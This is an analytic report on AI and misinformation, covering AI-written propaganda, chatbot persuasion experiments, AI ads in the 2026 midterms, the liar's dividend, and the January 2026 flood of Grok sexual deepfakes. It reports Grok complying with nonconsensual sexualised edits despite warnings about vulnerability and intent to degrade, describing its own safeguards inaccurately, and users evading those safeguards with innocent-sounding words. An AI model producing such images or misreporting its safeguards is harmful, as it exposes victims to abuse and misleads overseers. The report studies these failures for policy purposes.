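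The argument assumes that the harm occurs when somebody reads a false claim and comes to believe it, but propagandists can have other aims. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the elections of 2024. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation. In India they also spoke to political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made the material.

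Taiwanese interviewees were less worried about any one lie than about flooding, in which many accounts push one story until others disappear from view. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared it to an attack that knocks out a website with too many requests. AI makes flooding harder to detect because it can reword the same message endlessly, whereas spammers used to paste identical text into hundreds of posts. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice captions that are too alike, and that ChatGPT can vary them. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* connects this with the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly. Daepp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake posts for a genuine consensus when they were reworded than when they were identical.

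AI also makes it easy to avoid the language mistakes that used to expose some foreign operations. Taiwanese defenders, for example, recognised some operations by errors in converting mainland China's simplified characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan.

Daepp and colleagues agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that deceptive deepfakes of politicians were rare and that realistic fakes were possible before, but they disagree about why the deepfakes were rare. They argue that Indian creators held back mainly because they feared arrest, lawsuits or losing the reputation they lived on. Several made their AI images obviously artificial, and one consultant found that the message got across anyway. Quality and cost did not stop anyone with some technical skill. Technologists avoided safeguards by running open models on their own machines, and campaigns paid influencers and content farms to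 distribute their material.

This is still a society framing, but it leads to different expectations. If saturated demand limits political deepfakes, they should stay unimportant everywhere. If the law and reputation limit them, anonymous accounts and foreign operators should use AI freely, because they have little to fear from either. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because creators had an obvious reason to describe themselves as careful, and Daepp and colleagues interviewed none in Taiwan. The researchers also did not measure how any of the material affected its audience.

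### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Generative propaganda*, had a rare chance to study a foreign operation before and after it started using AI. DC Weekly looked like a local American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light.

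Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site started using a language model, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before. It also covered a wider range of subjects, because the model could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet and give it the desired slant. To test whether quality had fallen, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. Readers found both sets about equally persuasive and the site equally credible.

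The timing makes it likely that AI caused the increase, though Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. AI's effect on the site's influence is less clear. Copying and pasting already took almost no effort. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that the operators could slip in false stories they had crafted with more care. One of these, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, appeared in tens of thousands of social media posts, some by members of Congress. Wack and colleagues counted articles, not readers, so they can't say whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in more readers.

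A more recent case is harder to reconcile with the view that AI makes content cheaper but not distribution. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 invented news stories, by seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write their copy, and that legitimate outlets published some of it. Good writing gave the operation access to the outlets' existing audiences. Skilled human writers could have done the same, but hiring seven to write in the languages of several countries would be expensive.

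### Changing minds in an experiment

The best evidence against the demand argument comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot that tries to change their mind. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults rate a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rate it again. They compared their results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

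*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes similar experiments about real candidates, which Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature*. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and another team in 2026, compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

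| Experiment | Participants | Average shift straight afterwards, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland, 2025 | 1,530 and 2,118 | About 10 points among opposing voters |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Britain, 2025 | 76,977 responses | 9.4 points; an estimated 15.9 with the most persuasive set-up |
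| Hackenburg and colleagues, British issues, 2026 | 4,055 | 12.9 points for AI and 8.3 for champion debaters, in the first experiment |

The figures for Lin and colleagues come from Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choices below one percentage point.

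Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that it would be extremely hard to convince people of false information they disagree with. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. This is strong evidence against any theory in which people only accept what they already believe, but weaker evidence against a theory about falsehoods in a social media feed, because the models were arguing for ordinary policies, mostly with accurate claims. The smaller American effects also fit the idea that voters in a polarised contest are harder to persuade, although the surveys differed in other ways.

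The models persuaded people by giving them facts, or claims that sounded like facts. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, and telling the model to provide information worked best, ahead of storytelling and moral appeals. Giving the model personal details about the participant increased persuasion by less than one point. But models that made more claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

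The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. So training a model to be strictly truthful would leave voters better informed, but it probably wouldn't make the model much less persuasive.

### Reaching people outside an experiment

These participants had agreed to take part and were paid. A campaign has to find voters willing to spend ten minutes arguing with an AI, and most people are unlikely to do that.

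A chatbot can be 40 times as persuasive per person as a television advertisement and still change fewer votes if it reaches far fewer people. Suppose a city has a million voters. The chatbot changes the vote of 4 in every 100 people who talk to it, but only 5,000 people do, so it changes 200 votes. The advertisement changes the vote of only 1 in 1,000 viewers, but half the voters see it, so it changes 500.

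*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning, when the cost of getting people's attention is included. That is a meaningful saving but not a dramatic one, and the paper warns that it is difficult to put chatbots in front of large numbers of people.

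The effects also fade. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the shift among Americans remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the 2026 conversations and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect had disappeared. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote or talk to them repeatedly.

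If conversation adds little to persuasion, it is easier to reach people, because a written message can go to everybody. The evidence on whether it adds much conflicts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Even then, the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, at least among participants who were paid to read it.

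The companies that run general-purpose chatbots don't have to look for an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already use them every week. These companies also decide how the chatbots answer, so if one of them, or a government putting pressure on it, wanted its chatbot to favour a party, reaching voters would mostly not be a problem. So far, few people ask chatbots about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8 percent of American adults had asked one about the 2026 election, and people mostly want facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than advice on how to vote. But this is the part of the problem where safety measures on the model itself make most sense, because the developer would be the source of the harm and a filter on someone's email or feed would not stop it.

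### The American midterms of 2026

Counts from 2024 quickly went out of date. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI. By September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the October figures as 220 ads and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, reports that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. All of these figures are probably undercounts, since the project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring.

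Some of the ads were plainly meant to mislead or at least to smear. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Citizens for Sanity posted six ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico proclaims that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries her children past. Staging such scenes with a convincing double would probably have cost more than a few hundred dollars, so the 2024 estimate may no longer hold for the best videos.

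But campaigns paid the $187 million to promote the ads, and they would have paid it for ads with human actors too. In that respect the figure supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since distribution was still the expensive part. It shows that campaigns have adopted the technology, but it is weak evidence of how much deception they added.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) calls Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, yet he won, and the side with most of the money did badly. These results are evidence against AI ads having an overwhelming effect. They don't rule out an effect of a percentage point or two, because Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and a party can lose in a bad year even with good advertising.

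### Which remedies have a measured effect

Refusals by AI models have not stopped election fakes. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed, who took part, reports that models were still making fake election images shortly before the vote. Refusals do have some effect on casual users. Daepp and colleagues note that AI images circulating during a border conflict in India showed at most cartoonish blood, which is consistent with image generators blocking anything more violent. Determined users have other options, such as open-weight models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, extra training made an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

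Refusing all political requests would also block mostly honest uses. Half of the known political uses of AI in 2024 were not deceptive, and the honest share of all uses must be far higher, because databases of deepfakes don't record ordinary uses such as translating a leaflet. Each refusal would also prevent little harm if the person refused could make a simple fake without AI.

In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Few developers would impose these limits on all their users, most of whom want quick, full answers, but a messaging platform could perhaps impose them on automated accounts.

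The most promising model-level fix in these studies is a small fee that links each user to a payment account. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones from the company ElevenLabs after it began charging $1 a month. The amount was negligible, but people who fear legal trouble don't want to be identifiable. This is an observation by fact-checkers rather than a measured effect, and a fee won't deter a foreign state or anyone running an open model at home.

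Watermarks and labels show where a message came from, but they don't seem to make it less persuasive. Everyone in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and still changed their views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Labels might work better on fake videos, which depend on viewers taking them for real recordings. Watermarks are easy to remove, but Daepp and colleagues expect many creators to leave default ones in place, and think that removing one could serve as evidence of intent to deceive.

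Action against fake accounts fits the flooding problem best. Rewording hides the copying from someone who reads a single post, but a platform can see hundreds of accounts pushing the same story at the same hour. There is little evidence on how well this works, and some evidence that operators move to new sites. Within months of DC Weekly's exposure, several near-identical sites had appeared under the names of other American cities. Daepp and colleagues suggest that platforms show an account's past record even after it changes its name, so that operators have less to gain from starting again. The proposal is sensible, but nobody in their study had tried it.

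Fact-checking may gain more from AI than it loses. Waldron describes an experiment in which arguments from a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when they thought they were talking to a human expert. Chatbots also consistently disputed election conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's tests. In a separate audit that Bode and Groome describe, answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. An error in one answer out of fifteen is still too many if it sends somebody to the wrong polling station. Chatbots also help only people who ask them. Most of the fact-checkers in Taiwan and India still published their findings as text, while the false stories were moving to short videos.

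Media literacy has to do more than teach people to trust their sense that something is off. In the 2026 experiments, listeners' sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Daepp and colleagues cite more encouraging research on warning people in advance about the stories they are likely to meet. This seems to protect voters of different parties, and it doesn't require them to spot a fake by looking at it.

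On this evidence, society-level measures seem more promising than model-level ones against misinformation from people who misuse AI, mostly because those people can easily avoid model-level measures. There is still little good data on how well society-level measures work, so a government that funded them would be relying partly on assumption.

### The liar's dividend

AI can help politicians lie even if they never use it, because once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. This is called the *liar's dividend*. A minister filmed taking a bribe doesn't have to prove that the video is fake, since it may be enough if supporters are unsure.

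Politicians can also dismiss real evidence as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the real dangers of synthetic media, then set it aside as a different problem from misinformation. That is reasonable for a study of fakes, but their 78 cases can't be used to measure the problem, because a false denial leaves no fake to enter in the database. Politicians could deny evidence before AI, but claiming that a clear video of oneself was forged used to be much less plausible. AI probably adds something here that cheap fakes did not.

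Model-level safeguards would do little to stop people from dismissing real videos as deepfakes. The excuse works as long as some tool could have made the video, even if one company's model refuses to. Frequent warnings about deepfakes might even make the excuse more believable.

Detection tools can help, but their mistakes are harmful in this situation. Out of 1,000 genuine clips, a tool that wrongly flags 5 percent would give 50 politicians an apparently scientific reason to call a real recording fake. Chatbots are no substitute, because most of those the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, even their own.

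It seems more useful to prove that real footage is real. Some cameras and apps attach a tamper-evident record to a picture when someone takes it, and the record stays with the picture through later edits. Human rights workers already use such a system, and several journalists told Daepp and colleagues that they wanted a quick way to check such records. But someone who secretly films a minister may have an old phone or want to stay anonymous. If these records became normal, the minister could cite the lack of one as a sign that the footage was fake. Courts and newsrooms would still have to rely on witnesses, on other recordings of the same event and on whether the minister's story makes sense.

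### Findings that should change people's minds

Both sides could learn most from data on audiences. Wack and colleagues' method could be extended to a few dozen propaganda sites that adopted AI at different times, counting genuine readers as well as articles. If readership rose with output, especially among people who were not already partisans, Kapoor and Narayanan would have to give up the claim that extra supply only competes for the same attention. If output doubled and readership stayed flat, people who attribute misinformation to AI capability should accept that production capacity had not limited the sites' readership.

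A field experiment could test whether chatbots persuade voters outside paid studies. A campaign could offer a chatbot conversation to a random half of the voters on its list, then survey both halves just after the election, including everyone who ignored the offer. A difference of one point between the halves would be larger than most advertising achieves, and it would justify treating persuasive models as a danger in their own right. If there were no difference, the large effects in earlier experiments would apply mainly to people paid to take part.

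Daepp and colleagues' explanation can also be tested. They expect legal risk to deter creators the police can identify, but not anonymous or foreign ones. If a country began to prosecute deceptive political deepfakes and local influencers kept making as many as before, then fear of the law had not been holding them back.

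## Sexual deepfakes: what restricting Grok did

Model-level fixes should work better against sexual deepfakes than against political misinformation, because many of the abusers are casual and honest users lose little when a model refuses. A rough test came in January 2026, when X and its sister company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, restricted a tool that people had been using publicly to undress strangers in images. Several things changed within two weeks and there was no comparison group, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate. Still, the restrictions affected real abusers, whom laboratory tests of safeguards can't include.

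### From an editing button to a flood

In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada distinguishes three ways of using Grok. The Grok account on X replies in public threads, so anyone can see the images it makes. The chatbot inside X and the separate website and app reply in private, so other people see the results only if the user shares them.

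Grok's account on X could edit photographs from about April 2025, and an upgrade in July made Grok better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's, which took the user to the Grok website. Requests to undress people were already increasing that month, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

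AI Forensics, Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, and Mahima Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, give the order of events that followed:

| January 2026 | Pressure from outside | What the companies changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | French authorities open an investigation; the European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | Nothing that users could see, though Musk threatens people who make illegal images with consequences |
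| 9 | Britain's prime minister is open to banning X; three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove the apps | Only paying subscribers can make images with Grok on X |
| 10–14 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; California and Ofcom, the British media regulator, open investigations | On the 14th, X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocks such images more widely within X in places where they are illegal |

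### Counting the images

The widely repeated figures in the millions come from two separate estimates. Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

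The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from those days were sexualised, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The estimate includes images of men and children, and the group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised.

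In the same sample, 101 images appeared to show children, which led to an estimate of more than 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty.

Neither estimate separates images made with the subject's consent from the rest. But AI Forensics found that 95 percent of mentions of the Grok account were replies to someone else's post, which means few users could have been editing pictures of themselves.

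Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose work Nolan describes, tracked Grok's account for 24 hours. It posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79. Oh's count roughly agrees with the *Times* estimate, which works out at about 8,300 an hour. The ratio of 85 to 1 is a better measure of how much Grok added to what was publicly visible than of its share of all the sexual deepfakes that people made. Many of Grok's pictures on X stopped at bikinis or underwear, while deepfake sites specialise in more explicit material. Nudify tools also give their pictures to customers in private, where Oh could not have counted them.

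The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected 1,625 requests to Grok in one hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that 72 percent of the requests concerned women, and 98 percent of those were sexual. Requests about men were more often meant to ridicule them. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, and CIR concluded that X could have blocked the common phrases quickly without much effect on other users.

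That is probably right, but the sample makes it look easier than it would be. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so it was bound to find repeated wording and miss people who phrased things differently. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" got past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Some users certainly looked for workarounds, and on 9 January CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two that people were using to make child sexual abuse material. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked too. A list of banned phrases would have stopped many casual abusers, but someone would have had to keep updating it to stop the others.

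### A large fall on X

AI Forensics has the best before-and-after measurement. Between 25 December and 1 January, 53 percent of the images it sampled from the Grok account showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10 percent. Verified users made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and virtually all afterwards.

Estimating the fall in numbers requires combining these shares. Suppose the account used to make 100 images an hour, 53 of them showing people in minimal clothing. If paying users kept making their 22 images and requested minimal clothing as often as everyone else, the paywall alone would cut the 53 to about 12. If only a tenth of those 22 images now showed people in minimal clothing, the number would be about 2. On these assumptions, the public abuse fell by about 96 percent, mostly because of the paywall.

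This is surprising, since most critics thought the paywall useless. Britain's government said the paywall turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted heavily, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified. Both objections apply to the people who kept access, but a subscription costs money and leaves billing details, either of which may deter someone acting on a whim. The Indian fact-checkers likewise saw fewer voice clones after ElevenLabs began charging $1. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, though this is a problem mainly with abusers who are willing to plan.

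The second part of the fall is harder to explain, because a drop in users would not by itself make the remaining requests less sexual. xAI had probably begun filtering before X announced the block on 14 January, or paying users may have become cautious once they knew that X could identify them. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, as the craze passed and press coverage became hostile, but this seems unlikely to explain most of it, given how abruptly unpaid users disappeared from the sample.

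Conger and colleagues found that after the block, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, which X's rule covered, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Some users switched to requesting those, since the rule allowed them.

### Less change in private

Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot by giving it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking it to put the person in sexual or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January and 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop from 82 to 67 percent could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The reporters agreed that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images in the same volume.

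In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade that person. Grok complied even though it had the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say models usually lack.

The Grok website and app had even fewer restrictions. When the paywall began on X, the app still let people make pictures without subscribing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). CIR found that the website didn't require a login. The day after X announced the block, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics could still upload a photograph to the site and have Grok put the person in a bikini. Bouchaud said the site also produced kinds of nudity that Grok on X would not (Matthews, 2026). According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the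 Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok, when asked the next day, replied that nobody could reliably make explicit images with it any more. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence. The 2,000 conversations are also an uncertain guide to ordinary use, because outsiders can normally see only conversations that someone has shared. There is no comparable sample from December, so nobody can tell whether abuse on the website rose or fell when X became stricter.

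In June, *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on the website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI removed the images the magazine found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

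### Capability, safeguards or network

The Reuters reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is good evidence that a company could make a popular chatbot refuse plain requests of this kind in early 2026. It also weakens the simplest capability explanation, because ChatGPT and Gemini can edit photographs too, and Grok had been doing it on X for about eight months before the flood. The ability to edit photographs was necessary, but it doesn't explain why the flood came from Grok or why it came in December.

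The comparison is much weaker evidence of how much abuse better safeguards would have prevented. The reporters made simple requests, and a determined person can often get further, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's audit showed. CIR describes rival tools as "far less visibly abused", and "visibly" matters because most of what ChatGPT makes stays in private conversations that nobody outside OpenAI can count. Some people may also have gone to Grok after other chatbots refused them, in which case Grok's numbers would include abuse that those refusals had moved there.

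The network explanation accounts for things that weak safeguards alone do not. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph and have the altered version appear beneath it, where her friends and followers would see it. Other users could see that the request had worked and copy the wording, which may be one reason CIR's sample was so repetitive. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the *Times* that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform's problem with AI-made sexual images extends well beyond Grok.

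But the website had no such audience and produced more explicit pictures than the account did. Meta also owns large social networks, and its model refused. Weak safeguards therefore seem to best explain why people could make the images at all, whichever way they used Grok. The social network X explains why so many people made them at once and why the victims suffered in public. The new button and Musk's own posts probably explain the timing.

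If xAI had made Grok refuse what its rivals refuse, it would have blocked most simple requests on X, in the chatbot and on the website. If it had only disconnected Grok from X, it would have spared victims the public humiliation, but the website would have kept making the pictures. On this evidence, changing the model was the better measure, and both the capability framing and the society framing describe part of what went wrong.

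The companies have preferred to blame users, telling the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. Hart and Honoré described this tendency to stop looking for causes once a deliberate act is found. The commissioner rejected the argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Others think the weak safeguards were deliberate. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general called them "not a failure but a feature" in a lawsuit filed in November. Oregon sued the same day. The companies reply that they acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most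 of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. So small a team could reflect either neglect or a deliberate choice.

### How far the pressure reached

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December, but the paywall came 12 days later and the block 17 days later, after governments had begun to threaten bans and two had blocked Grok. The timing makes it hard to believe that the companies would have acted as quickly if left alone, though it doesn't prove that any one government caused the change, and they also had advertisers and app stores to consider. Governments could also offer to lift their blocks in return for changes. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after X announced its restrictions, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis. In this case, society-level institutions brought about the model-level fix, so a funder choosing between the two would struggle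 to decide which was responsible for the result.

The restrictions were also strongest where the law was strongest. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, covers X but did not cover the Grok website or app in January, according to AI Forensics. CIR describes a similar gap in Britain. X limited its wider block to places where the images were illegal. The companies may have started where the abuse was most visible, but a regulator that can act only against a platform gives them little reason to fix the same model outside that platform.

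Even on X, the EU's rules had not led the company to look for the problem. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January and had not concluded it by early December. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

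The Canadian privacy commissioner finished investigating first, in June, and found that X and xAI had broken privacy law. By then the companies had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users. xAI could not give a figure for its website and app because it had no reliable way to count. The companies promised quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is solved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner cannot fine them or order them to do more.

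The risk of legal costs may have more effect. SpaceX, which now owns both companies, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Clubic. That sum would pay for a much larger safety team. If Virginia and Oregon win under their ordinary consumer protection laws, developers, or at least those with enough money to be worth suing, will have a reason to install such safeguards before they release an image editor.

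## Sexual deepfakes: does the abuse stop or move?

Lawsuits may change how xAI behaves because xAI has an address, assets and a reputation. Many forums and nudify tools have anonymous owners and can reopen under another name. Governments and companies therefore try to stop them by deleting pictures, closing sites or blocking payments. The standard objection is that users of a closed site will move to another one, which is called displacement.

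Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Within about a week, a site called MrDeepfakes opened, and it became one of the largest collections of sexual deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) measures what happened on three other forums when MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025.

### A new law and a closed site

A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the first American federal law aimed at sexual deepfakes. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request, but gave them until 19 May 2026 to comply. MrDeepfakes said it closed because a service provider had permanently cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the new law influenced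 the provider.

A forum can grow for reasons unrelated to these events, so comparing post counts before and after them would be misleading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the events. They built it from other pornographic sections of the same forum, weighted to best match the deepfake section's weekly activity before the vote. Suppose that 60 percent of one section's weekly posts plus 40 percent of another's had closely matched the deepfake section's total for six months. If that mix then predicts 1,000 posts a week and the deepfake section gets 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 additional posts a week.

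To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted it. If the law had a real effect, the deepfake section should depart from its forecast more than the others do. The researchers withheld the names of two of the three forums to avoid sending them visitors. The third is 4chan, an anonymous forum where posts disappear within days.

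| Section | Posts a week above or below forecast | Rank among the sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The 4chan figure includes replies, so it isn't a count of pictures. But in a sample of 1,000 posts that opened a discussion, 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

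### Growth as well as displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved the abuse. Their data give good reason to think the abuse did not decline on these forums, but weaker reason to think it came from MrDeepfakes. By the figures they cite, MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A's weekly posts alone rose by more than five times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier than its average, its former contributors can explain only a small part of the increase.

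Better AI tools could also explain the increase. The synthetic control can't rule this out because the comparison sections consist mostly of ordinary pornography, which does not become easier to make when image generators improve. Posts on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the vote, which also fits this explanation. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a British deadline for online platforms that month. They reran the analysis from the British deadline and still found an increase, but could not tell which event had caused it.

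The 4chan result is the largest and the least certain. An incident had taken the forum offline from 14 to 25 April, so it was still recovering when the House voted. With ten sections to compare, a meaningless gap would still have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking first. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can apply to pictures of people who don't exist, and users may have changed how they labelled their posts.

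The study also combines two events that happened a week apart, and its data end in September 2025. It therefore tests the loss of one site together with a criminal law that few people had seen enforced. It can't show whether requiring removal on request works, because that requirement began eight months after the data end. It also didn't measure the benefit to people depicted in fake videos that went offline with MrDeepfakes.

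### Since the removal duty began

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, warned a dozen websites in May 2026 to comply. No comparable study has yet measured how the number of pictures changed afterwards. The effect will probably be uneven across the three forums. Website A has no procedure for removal requests, and its technical records point to Belize. Website B generally honours requests. On 4chan, a picture may disappear on its own before anyone handles the complaint.

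Victims also have to know that a picture exists before they can ask for its removal. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from 4chan over 41 days from late January to early March 2026. Pictures of non-celebrities rarely left the discussion where they first appeared. The removal duty should help most on mainstream platforms, where a victim or her friends are likely to see the picture and the company has something to lose by ignoring her.

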